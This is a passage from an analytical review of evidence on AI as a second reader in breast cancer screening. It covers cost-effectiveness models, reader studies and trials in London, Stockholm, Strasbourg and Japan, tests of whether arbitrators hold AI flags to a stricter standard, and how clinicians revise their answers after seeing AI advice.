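Putting prices on these quantities can change the choice of threshold. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so an hour of arbitration can cost more than an hour of reading. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) uses average salaries of £113,962 for radiologists and £45,600 for radiographers. If radiographers did all the reading and radiologists all the arbitration, an arbitration that took five times as long as a reading would cost about 12.5 times as much. Measured in money, the saving in Kelly and colleagues' replay would fall from 32% to about 17%.

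*Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023) was the first full evaluation of an AI as second reader in the UK. It priced a human reading at £5.90 and a reading by the AI, Mia, at £4.72, which was the manufacturer's figure. Tests after a recall cost £314 on average, as much as 53 human readings. Over a woman's lifetime, replacing a reader with Mia saved £4.89 and lost the equivalent of less than an hour in full health, but both differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

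Specificity influenced the result much more than sensitivity did. Raising Mia's specificity from 97.3% to 99.0% increased the highest price worth paying for each reading from £5.50 to £8.85. Raising its sensitivity from 75.1% to 79.8% changed little. When Mia was a few percentage points worse than human readers on both measures, it was not worth using even for free.

The model understates the importance of missed cancers, which weakens the results' apparent support for a high threshold. It assumes that arbitrators recall every woman with cancer who reaches them, so in the model an AI miss does no harm if the first reader has flagged the woman. Real arbitrators dismissed many cancers. But the model also counts no loss of wellbeing from false alarms, which makes a low threshold look better than it should.

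Hill and Roadevin took their accuracy figures from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study. They used a much higher price for a human reading, £25.11, which reflects the actual mix of staff and the need for arbitration. The AI cost £5.91 per screen, including computer systems and oversight. They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

| Procedure | Cost per woman, compared with two readers | Health gain per woman |
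|---|---|---|
| One reader and the AI | £31.07 less | 0.00019 QALYs |
| AI alone | £159.55 less | 0.00009 QALYs |
| Two readers and the AI | £72.79 more | 0.00023 QALYs |

Adding the AI to two readers gave the largest health gain but cost £317,423 per QALY, far above the evaluation's £20,000 limit for good value. Compared with one reader and the AI, keeping the second reader cost about £104 more per woman for a further 0.00004 QALYs, or over £2 million per QALY. The AI alone was the cheapest option, but its effect on health was uncertain, ranging from a loss to a gain several times larger than any in the table. The model assumes that the AI finds cancers at the same stages as radiologists do. If the AI finds more cancers that would never have caused harm, all three AI procedures will look better than they are.

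The prices of a reading and a recall largely determine how many additional recalls a programme can afford. At Vargas-Palacios and colleagues' prices, replacing a reader saves £1.18 per screen, and a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the recall rate would cancel that saving. At Hill and Roadevin's prices, it saves £19.20 per screen. If each recalled woman had an ultrasound and a biopsy, costing at least £441, the recall rate could rise by about 4.4 points before that saving disappeared. The lower Danish threshold, with its rise of 0.66 points, would therefore lose money at the first set of prices and save money at the second, leaving aside the cost of arbitration and the value of earlier detection.

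Evaluations from other countries also favour pairing a radiologist with an AI, but their findings on using the AI alone conflict. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of AI-assisted reading with double reading, and Hill and Roadevin cite it as showing that AI could save money. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) modelled an AI that replaced one radiologist, with another radiologist settling disagreements. This saved money and improved health. According to MIMS's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?*, the AI alone improved health more but cost more and caused more false alarms. In Hill and Roadevin's model, by contrast, the AI alone was the cheapest option.

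## Reader studies in which people arbitrate

Researchers running a replay have to assume how arbitrators would have responded to an AI's flags, but in a reader study they can show arbitrators the flags. Lucy Warren and colleagues did this with thousands of cases in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026). They tested the Google AI from Kelly and colleagues' replay at two of that study's five English services.

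### The London study

Warren and colleagues started with 25,000 women from each of two London screening centres, screened mainly in 2016. They excluded 4,354 women whose mammograms the AI could not process and 44 with incomplete or conflicting records, leaving 45,602. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the mammogram. This period covers interval cancers and next-round cancers, which are found at the following screen three years later.

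The study compared two procedures, or "arms", on the same women. The human arm used the recorded decisions of the two original readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's output. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers examined the case together and decided whether to recall the woman. The first centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the second arbitrates every case that either reader flags. Twenty-two NHS readers made 8,732 arbitration decisions in total.

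Each pair first looked at the mammogram and, if there was one, the previous mammogram. They then saw the first reader's written opinion, along with either the second reader's opinion or the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. The AI calculates a score for each box, but the pairs did not see the scores, so a box barely above the threshold looked the same as one with a very high score.

The pairs also made new arbitration decisions for the human arm, based on the same two readers' opinions. Screening had originally found 352 cancers in these women. The new pairs dismissed 26 of the women with those cancers, but recalled 21 others whose cancers had originally been found only later. Two qualified panels can evidently reach different decisions on a fair number of women. If Warren and colleagues had compared the AI arm with the original decisions, they could not have separated this variation from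 the effect of the AI.

### Overall accuracy

| After arbitration | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Recall rate | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Arbitration rate, first centre | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Arbitration rate, second centre | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A sensitivity near 50% should be expected with such long follow-up. Of the 723 women who counted as having cancer, 371 were diagnosed only after the screening round, and some of their tumours may not have been visible on the mammogram. A panel that exactly repeated the programme's original decisions would have had a sensitivity of 48.7% (352 of 723).

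The AI arm's sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher than the human arm's (95% confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher), which easily met the study's target of being no more than 5 points worse. The same margin was very generous for specificity, because a 5-point loss would have more than doubled the recall rate. However, the specificity result did not depend on this margin. At the first centre, the AI arm's specificity was clearly better than the human arm's (97.0% against 96.4%).

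Arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre and by 22% at the second, where the human readers' flags already led to many more arbitrations than at the first. Kelly and colleagues report that the second readers at both centres could see the first reader's decision. Some of the new disagreements may therefore have arisen because the AI that replaced the second reader could not copy that decision.

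### Early detections lost at arbitration

A large change occurred during arbitration, but the overall figures do not show it. In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two readers, human or AI, had flagged the woman.

| When the cancer was found | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
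| Between screens (interval) | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 women with cancer and the human arm 403, a difference of 17%. Kelly and colleagues calculated a similar gain in their replay, which stopped before arbitration. After arbitration, the totals were 356 and 347, a difference of less than 3%.

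Almost all of the AI's advantage had been in interval and next-round cancers. The AI arm flagged 124 women with these cancers and recalled 31, while the human arm flagged 51 and recalled 21. The remaining advantage of ten women is small compared with the differences between the old and new panels in the human arm. Warren and colleagues conclude that using the AI as second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

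The fall from about a third to less than a tenth probably overstates the true loss, because many of the AI's marks in women with cancer were in the wrong place, as in Kelly and colleagues' replay. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but it marked the right spot in only 16% and 15%.

A live study needs years of follow-up to measure how many cancers arbitration dismissed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that consensus meetings reduced 2,264 flagged women to 838 recalls, with the same 115 cancers counted before and after the meetings. That total cannot include cancers among the dismissed women, because they had no further tests.

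### Whether the dismissals were mistakes

In the AI arm, the pairs dismissed 2,307 of the AI's false alarms and upheld 817. They also dismissed its flags on 93 women who had cancer. About one in 26 of the women whose AI flags they dismissed had cancer, roughly six times the rate among women whom both the first reader and the AI had cleared.

Recalling all 2,400 would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. By the break-even rule, this would be worthwhile only if missing one of these cancers did at least 25 times as much harm as a false alarm, assuming that further tests would have found all 93 cancers. If they had found only the 48 that the AI is known to have marked in at least one correct place, missing a cancer would have to do about 49 times as much harm.

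The clearest mistakes involve 13 of the 93 women, because the original programme recalled them and found their cancers. The other 80 had interval or next-round cancers. Some of those tumours might have been too small for further tests to confirm, and finding some of the others three years sooner might have made little difference. No one can tell from the records how many women would have benefited.

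The pairs had a hard task because only 584 of the 8,732 cases they arbitrated across both arms were positive, even with the long follow-up. After dismissing a dozen false alarms, an arbitrator has to recognize a correct flag that may look much the same.

### Why the pairs dismissed correct flags

Other experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, so Warren and colleagues could check the AI's marks against those locations.

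| Where the AI placed its marks | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer only | 24 |
| On the cancer and elsewhere | 20 |
| On one cancer but not on another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

Misplaced marks adequately explain the 36 dismissals in the last row. Warren and colleagues also suggest that superfluous marks distracted the pairs. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. But the 1.27 includes the misplaced marks on the 36 women, so it partly reflects the same location problem. Distraction is a possible explanation mainly for the 20 women with marks both on the cancer and elsewhere.

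Earlier mammograms are a more plausible cause of the remaining dismissals. The pairs could compare a suspicious area with its appearance three years before, but the AI analysed only the current images. Of the 93 women, 75.3% had earlier images, compared with 50.5% of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. When earlier images were available, the pairs said these had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the 93 cases. (The paper gives both 65.7% and 71%.)

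This evidence is weaker than it looks. The pairs said the same about 60.0% of all AI-arm cases with earlier images, which is not much lower. First-time attenders have no earlier images and produce many false alarms, so they would lower the share of arbitrated cases with earlier images whether or not such images lead people to dismiss cancers. In Kelly and colleagues' replay, 86% of all women had attended before, so 75.3% is not unusually high.

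Records from Aberdeen support the explanation more directly. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that reviewers there dismissed the AI's flags for 1,290 women whom no human reader had flagged. In 53.6% of these cases the reviewers gave the lack of any notable change since the last mammogram as a reason, and in another 30.2% they judged that the marked area had benign features. A lack of change is good evidence that an area is harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged.

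None of this fully explains why the pairs dismissed the 24 women whose only AI mark was on the cancer. Perhaps the readers could not see what the AI had responded to. Twelve of the 21 readers who completed a survey thought the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, which are often harmless), and 12 distrusted it in cases with earlier images.

Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each mark, naming the type of abnormality and including earlier images in the AI's analysis. They also mention recalling women with very high AI scores without arbitration. This would detect the dismissed cancers early only if they had such scores, and arbitrators could no longer cancel high-scoring false alarms.

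### How much time the AI saved

The 36% to 44% saving in reader time that Xi and Golden reported comes from Warren and colleagues' estimates for the first and second centres. Warren and colleagues count an arbitration as five readings, as Kelly and colleagues do, but they express the saving as a percentage of the human arm's readings, leaving that arm's arbitrations out of the total.

| | First centre | Second centre |
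|---|---|---|
| Readings saved | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations added | 1,267 | 567 |
| Net saving, in readings | 16,684 | 19,748 |
| Net saving as a share of the human arm's readings | 36% | 44% |
| Net saving as a share of its readings and arbitrations | 33% | 34% |
| The same, with double reading of women the AI cannot process | 31% | 31% |

The difference between the centres comes almost entirely from the choice of total. The second centre does nearly three times as many arbitrations in the human arm, so leaving them out makes its saving look larger. The final row is close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for all five services by counting arbitration on both sides.

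Counting each additional arbitration as five readings may overstate the work involved. In Aberdeen, 63% of the reviews of flags raised only by the AI took no more than 30 seconds, and about 90% took no more than a minute. But two or three people took part in each decision, which multiplies the staff time.

### A Japanese study with a different result

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography* (2024), Nakai and colleagues found a clearer gain in sensitivity. They took an AI developed on American and British mammograms, adapted it to Japanese ones, and tested it with five pairs of readers, each with one senior and one junior. The test contained 278 cases, 90 of them positive.

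In the routine procedure, the senior reader reviewed every case with the junior's reading available and made the final decision. In the AI procedure, the senior reviewed only the cases on which the AI and the junior disagreed. With the AI, average sensitivity rose by 7.6 percentage points and specificity fell by 3.4 points. The senior readers did not have to review 71% of the cases. The five pairs also agreed more with one another about whom to recall, partly because they all now had the AI as one of their two readers.

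When the AI and the junior disagreed, the senior sided with the junior in 63% of cases, according to *AI Dual Read Breast Cancer Screening*, a summary of the study. Siding with the junior led to additional missed cancers, while siding with the AI led to slightly more false alarms. As in London, people often sided against the AI when it was right, but in Japan they accepted enough of its correct answers to raise sensitivity.

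Several differences could explain this. Almost a third of the Japanese cases were positive, so the senior readers had more reason to take a flag seriously. The study counted only cancers confirmed within 12 months, so it excluded the later cancers that London's arbitrators mostly dismissed. The AI also had similar sensitivity to nine of the ten readers but higher specificity. Finally, if the AI and the junior reader both flagged a woman, no senior could cancel the recall, whereas London's second centre arbitrated those cases too.

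In ordinary screening, the AI procedure would probably raise far more false alarms for each extra cancer found. In the test, it found about seven more cancers per pair of readers and raised about six more false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts among 10,000 women, 100 of whom had cancer, the procedure would find about eight more cancers and raise about 337 more false alarms. The changes might not be the same in screening, because readers who expect few cancers may dismiss more flags.

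The comparison also has a design weakness. For each disagreement, the senior answered once after seeing only the junior's reading and again after also seeing the AI's. The senior may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, so an arbitrator who saw both readings from the start might have followed the AI more often.

### What test conditions may distort

The London study used a representative mix of cases, which avoided the most obvious distortion. But its pairs of readers worked outside normal hours, in batches of ten cases, and their decisions had no effect on patients. In practice, readers may recall women more readily for fear of missing a cancer, or less readily because their clinic is already full, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Conditions were the same in both arms, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual percentages.

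Inexperience is more likely to have affected only the AI arm. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video, 100 example cases with answers and a pilot of 28 cases. At the end, 15 of the 21 who completed the survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Readers who learned the outcomes of their decisions might learn to recognise the AI's better flags, but after months of false alarms they might also dismiss flags more quickly. The pairs always knew which opinion came from the AI, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that knowing this changed how often readers corrected errors.

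Live screening can test some of these effects. In November 2026 England launched a trial expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A live trial can also show whether first readers decide differently when the other reader is an AI, which neither the London study nor a replay could test. If they do, different cases will reach the arbitrators.

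## Whether arbitrators treat AI flags differently

In London, the arbitrators knew which opinions came from the AI, and they dismissed its flags on 93 women with cancer. They might have dismissed the same flags from a colleague. To test this, researchers need human and AI flags that go to the same arbitrators. A trial in Stockholm collected such flags during live screening, and an experiment in Strasbourg hid the source of the flags from readers in half of the cases.

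### The ScreenTrustCAD trial

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women who attended one Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, read every mammogram. Neither radiologist saw the other's answer or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists, not necessarily the two who had read her mammogram, held a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall her. At the meeting they could see the AI's score for the whole examination, and its outline and score for each suspicious area. Lunit helped fund the trial.

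Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could estimate the results of other procedures by counting only some of the flags.

| Readers whose flags count | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| First radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

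When AI replaced the second radiologist, 21% more women went to the consensus meeting, but 73 fewer women were recalled and 11 more cancers were found. The trial's target was for screening with the AI to find at least 85% as many cancers as two radiologists did, and it easily met that target.

In the second row, participants in the consensus meeting also knew the second radiologist's answer, so it is not quite a test of one radiologist working with an AI. Dembrower and colleagues think this put the AI at a disadvantage. When only the AI had flagged a woman, participants knew that both radiologists had found nothing suspicious, which may have made them more likely to dismiss the flag.

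The same knowledge could also have improved the AI's results. If the AI and the second radiologist both flagged a woman, her cancer counts towards the second row, but in practice no second radiologist would have been there to support the AI's flag. In a later analysis of the trial, 61 cancers had flags from the AI and just one of the radiologists. If the second radiologist flagged half of these, the AI's advantage would have disappeared if the meeting had dismissed just 11 of those 30 or so.

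### Recalls and cancers by who flagged the woman

The later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), covers 54,991 of the women and sorts the flagged cases by the source of the flag. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its counts.

| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per flagged woman | Cancers per recalled woman |
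|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 9.7% | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 28% | 34% |

The AI and single radiologists flagged almost the same number of women whom no other reader had flagged. The consensus meeting recalled three times as many women when the flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the AI, but found fewer than half as many cancers among them. There were about 28 false alarms for each cancer found from the radiologists' flags, compared with 3.5 from the AI's.

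The gap is much smaller per flagged woman. The rates are 1.0% for the AI (19 cancers) and 0.5% for the radiologists (nine), a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.06). The AI's lead also depends partly on ductal carcinoma in situ. For invasive cancers only, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives yields of 13% for recalls on the AI's flag alone and 3.07% for recalls on one radiologist's. These yields correspond to about ten or eleven invasive cancers for the AI and eight for the radiologists, so the two were nearly equal per flagged woman.

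The evidence for a difference is stronger for women with two flags. The meeting recalled 57% of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had cleared, and found nine cancers. It recalled 39% of the women whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged, and found 61 cancers. An all-clear from the AI was strong evidence that a woman was healthy, but the meeting often recalled her anyway if both radiologists had flagged her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports an even lower yield in the German PRAIM study, with 20 cancers among 1,905 recalls of women whom the AI had tagged as normal.

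The 2025 analysis leaves out 590 women from the main trial, many of whom the meeting had recalled. Including them makes little difference. In the main trial's totals, 23 of the 855 women recalled without an AI flag were found to have cancer (2.7%), compared with 19 of the 87 recalled on the AI's flag alone (22%).

### Testing for a double standard

Dembrower and colleagues interpret these figures as "differential reliance" on the AI and on fellow radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. But they acknowledge that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case the lower recall rate would not show mistrust.

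Economists and statisticians have studied the same problem in lending and policing. If a bank approves fewer loans for one group of applicants, and those it approves repay more often, the bank may be holding that group to a stricter standard. Likewise, if arbitrators recall fewer of the women flagged by AI, and cancer is confirmed more often in those they recall, the arbitrators may be holding AI flags to a stricter standard.

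Suppose the consensus meeting estimates each woman's chance of cancer, r, from everything it knows, and recalls her if r is at least t. A double standard means that t is higher for AI flags than for human flags. Researchers cannot observe t, so they use two indirect tests:

- The benchmark test compares recall rates. It gives the wrong answer if one group simply contains fewer women who look likely to have cancer.
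- The outcome test compares the share of recalled women who have cancer. It can fail because that share is an average over everyone above t, including women far above it, and so does not reveal where t lies.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) call the outcome test's weakness "infra-marginality" in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. They found that this weakness made the test give misleading results in records of 4.5 million police stops.

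Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that the two tests together can be conclusive if the relative frequency of the two groups changes in only one direction as r rises. For example, AI flags could make up a growing share of cases as r rises, but that share could not shrink and then grow. Under this condition, a group with both a lower recall rate and a higher cancer yield must face a higher t.

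If the condition holds, the meeting must have applied a stricter standard to AI flags. Suppose instead that t were the same for both groups, or lower for AI flags. The condition implies that one group's risks are higher than the other's throughout the range. If the AI flags had the higher risks, the meeting would have recalled at least as large a share of them as of the other group, but it recalled a smaller share. If they had the lower risks, the cancer yield among women recalled from AI flags would have been no higher than in the other group, but it was higher.

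The Stockholm counts pass both tests, for lone flags and for pairs of flags, so the conclusion depends on whether the condition holds. In the invented figures below, the condition fails, and arbitrators who apply a single standard to all flags still produce the trial's results for lone flags.

| Estimated chance of cancer | AI-only flags | Lone radiologist flags |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 1,800 | 1,595 |
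| 3.4% | 0 | 263 |
| 22% | 86 | 0 |

A meeting that recalled every woman with at least a 3% chance of cancer would recall 86 of the women the AI flagged and find about 19 cancers. It would recall 263 of the women the radiologists flagged and find about nine. The meeting in this example applies the same threshold to both groups, so the difference doesn't come from treating the AI unfairly. The AI's flags are easier to sort because each is either clearly harmless or quite suspicious, while the radiologists' flags include many borderline cases.

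Real flags may differ somewhat in this way. Radiologists rule out obviously harmless marks before flagging a woman, so their flags tend to be ambiguous. An AI may flag harmless calcifications that a radiologist can dismiss at a glance, along with a few real tumours that become convincing once someone points them out. Gaebler and Goel expect their condition to hold when accurate decisions are about equally difficult for both groups. They found it held approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, bail and police stops, but nobody has checked it for flags on mammograms.

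A double standard can't be the whole explanation either. If the AI's and the radiologists' lone flags carried the same mix of risks, a meeting that was more lenient with the radiologists' flags would have found at least as many cancers among them. It found nine, compared with 19 among the AI's. Chance could explain that difference, but not the difference between 61 and nine cancers among women with two flags. The AI's flags must have included more women with a high chance of cancer. The meeting may also have been too strict with the AI's other flags, but the counts aren't enough to establish that.

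### Cancers among the dismissed women

The meeting dismissed 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. If it had recalled women flagged only by the AI as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, it would have recalled about 181 of these women. About six of the 181 would have needed to have a detectable cancer for these extra recalls to find cancer as often as recalls based on one radiologist's flag.

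Follow-up could show whether there were that many, by counting later cancers among women whose flags the meeting dismissed. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up for this purpose. It ended for the last women in May 2024, but the researchers had not published the results by early December 2026. They cannot use it to compare the interval cancer rates of the different procedures, because every woman went through the same combined process.

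Indirect evidence comes from a newer Swedish trial, which Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. A different AI tool assessed 59,810 women with normal mammogram results and rated 4,555 of them as having a high risk of a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these high-risk women to either an offer of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or ordinary screening alone. Over 27 months, they counted delayed detections, meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. There were 26 per 1,000 women with ordinary screening alone, five per 1,000 among those offered MRI, and just under three per 1,000 among women whom the tool rated as low risk.

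At a rate of 26 per 1,000, the 1,800 dismissed women in Stockholm would include about 47 with a delayed cancer, far more than six. But that tool is designed to find women whose cancers are hard to see on a mammogram, and MRI is more sensitive than the extra mammograms and ultrasound that usually follow a recall. So many of the 47 might have had normal results even if they had been recalled.

The London study did have long follow-up. The figures in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* show that arbitrators recalled 41% of the flagged women later found to have cancer in the human arm and 25% in the AI arm. This is consistent with arbitrators holding the AI to a stricter standard, but the AI's misplaced marks could explain at least part of the gap.

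### The Strasbourg experiment

Randomly hiding whether a flag came from a person or an AI can separate the effect of the AI label from differences between the cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports such an experiment with 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI provided the first readings. Four other radiologists then read every woman's mammogram with the first reader's marks visible. They could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own, and their answer was final.

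For each case and second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reading came from the AI or a radiologist and, separately, whether to reveal the source. All marks appeared as the same kind of box so that their style would not identify the source.

Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 84 of 440 readings (19.1%) when they knew the source and in 60 of 440 (13.6%) when they did not. These percentages are shares of all readings, including those where the first reader was right. Revealing the source also improved the final decisions in a statistical model that accounted for whether the first reading was right.

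The paper's abstract attributes the rise to learning that the first reader was an AI, but the comparison in the results combines AI and human first readers, so knowing that a mark came from a colleague may have helped too. The second readers had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors, which they could use only when they knew the AI had made the marks.

Second readers were also better at overturning wrong readings from the AI than wrong readings from radiologists. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Most of this advantage came from dismissing false alarms. The AI made more of them than the radiologists did, and some were easy to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those on benign masses. The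 analysis did not adjust for how obvious each mistake was, so the result may reflect the kinds of errors the AI makes rather than second readers being more suspicious of it.

The second readers also dismissed 13 correct findings, all from the AI rather than the human first readers. They knew the source in seven of these cases and not in the other six. If distrust of the AI were the main cause, most of the dismissals should have happened when they knew the source. The tumours were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, which supports the explanation that the AI's correct flags are sometimes hard for people to confirm.

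Thirteen dismissals are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the label. Several may involve the same tumour, because all four second readers saw the same women. Second readers may also have sometimes guessed the source, for example from an unusual number of boxes, and the study does not report checking for this.

The rates would be different in ordinary screening. Almost 40% of the women had cancer, and the second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. After reweighting the results to a realistic cancer rate, the researchers estimated that the readers would have recalled 16.8% of women after a human first reading and 20.8% after an AI one, both several times the usual rate in England. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar effect of test conditions. Without AI, radiologists in that study flagged 59% of 758 examinations, while the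 original screening radiologists had flagged 34% of them.

### Source-blind arbitration

A programme could apply the same idea to its own disagreements by hiding who had flagged each woman:

1. The first reader and the AI each record an answer and the location of anything suspicious.
2. If they disagree, the software shows the marks in a standard format, with no names, scores or written comments.
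3. An arbitrator who has not seen the case before reviews the current and earlier images and decides.
4. The arbitrator guesses who made the marks, so that the programme can check whether the blinding works.
5. The system stores the source, and an auditor later compares recalls and cancers for AI and human flags.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI that measures the share of blood in the heart's left ventricle that each beat pumps out. The trial randomly assigned 3,495 stored ultrasound examinations to an initial measurement by either the AI or a sonographer, the specialist who normally does this. A cardiologist who did not know the source then adjusted and finalized the measurement.

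The cardiologists changed the AI's measurement by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of examinations, compared with 27.2% for the sonographers' measurements. The final figures in the AI group were also slightly closer to those other cardiologists had recorded when the patients were originally examined, so the cardiologists were not just deferring to whatever measurement they saw first.

The blinding largely worked. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly in 32% of examinations and wrongly in 24%, and were unsure in the rest. He and colleagues measured the blinding with Bang's blinding index, the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. The index was below 0.09 in both groups, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means every guess was right.

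To do this, He and colleagues had to limit what the AI displayed. It could have traced the heart in every frame of the video, but the cardiologists saw its tracing of only one heartbeat, because sonographers usually trace just one. The researchers also matched how often the AI and the sonographers used one view of the heart or two. The trial shows that blinding is possible, but it doesn't show what blinding changes, because no cardiologist worked with the source visible. Each examination also had only one initial measurement, so the cardiologists had no disagreement to settle.

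Mammography displays usually make it obvious whether a flag came from the AI or a human reader, as they did in London. Participants in the Stockholm consensus meeting saw numerical scores that no radiologist would produce. Even if all flags appear as identical boxes, an arbitrator may recognise the AI's flags because it tends to mark calcifications. An arbitrator who was also one of the original readers would know the source immediately.

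Removing these clues would also remove useful evidence. If the Stockholm trial had paired the AI with just one of its two radiologists, it would have found cancer in about 2.2% of the women flagged only by the AI and 0.9% of those flagged only by the radiologist. These estimates assume that each radiologist contributed half of the flags and cancers in the groups flagged by exactly one radiologist. An arbitrator who didn't know the source of a flag couldn't take this difference into account, treat an AI score just above the threshold differently from a very high one, or allow for the AI not having compared earlier mammograms. The Strasbourg results suggest that people can use such knowledge well.

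As a compromise, the arbitrator can record a decision without knowing the source of the flag, then see the source and the AI's score and revise the decision if necessary. This adds a step to every arbitration, but the programme can see how often this information changes a decision and, after follow-up, whether the changes were right.

A programme could also hide the source of the flag from arbitrators in a random half of its disagreements and compare recall rates. Randomisation would give both halves a similar mix of cases, which would remove the main obstacle to interpreting the Stockholm counts. If hiding the source raised the recall rate for AI-only flags from 4.6% to 7%, a programme would need about 1,500 such flags in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The Stockholm hospital had 1,886 in 14 months, so a hospital of that size would need about two years.

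## Experiments: how people revise when the AI contradicts them

An arbitrator usually has no answer of their own to defend. In a mandatory second look, the person who made the committed judgment may keep a wrong answer or give up a right one, and experiments on revision measure how often each happens. Each case records the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer. If each is marked right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns.

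| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial revision |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejection of correct advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful revision |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejection of wrong advice |
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer, kept |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Shared right answer, abandoned |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error, kept |
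| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error, corrected |

The beneficial revision rate is the number of beneficial revisions divided by the number of cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. The harmful revision rate is the number of harmful revisions divided by the number of cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. Both rates would be 100% for a person who always followed the AI and 0% for one who never changed an answer. Someone who can tell good advice from bad has a high beneficial rate and a low harmful one.

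### Seven clinical studies

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) counted how often each of the eight patterns occurred in seven studies where clinicians answered before seeing the AI's answer. Radiologists looked for knee injuries on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and medical professionals classified heartbeats on electrocardiograms (ECGs). In the other four studies, doctors judged endoscopy images or videos. The X-ray study and the colorectal endoscopy study used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones.

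The rates and percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Beneficial revisions | Harmful revisions | First answers right | AI right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 46 of 284 (16%) | 21 of 223 (9%) | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| ECG | 71 of 173 (41%) | 12 of 83 (14%) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 75 of 485 (15%) | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% |
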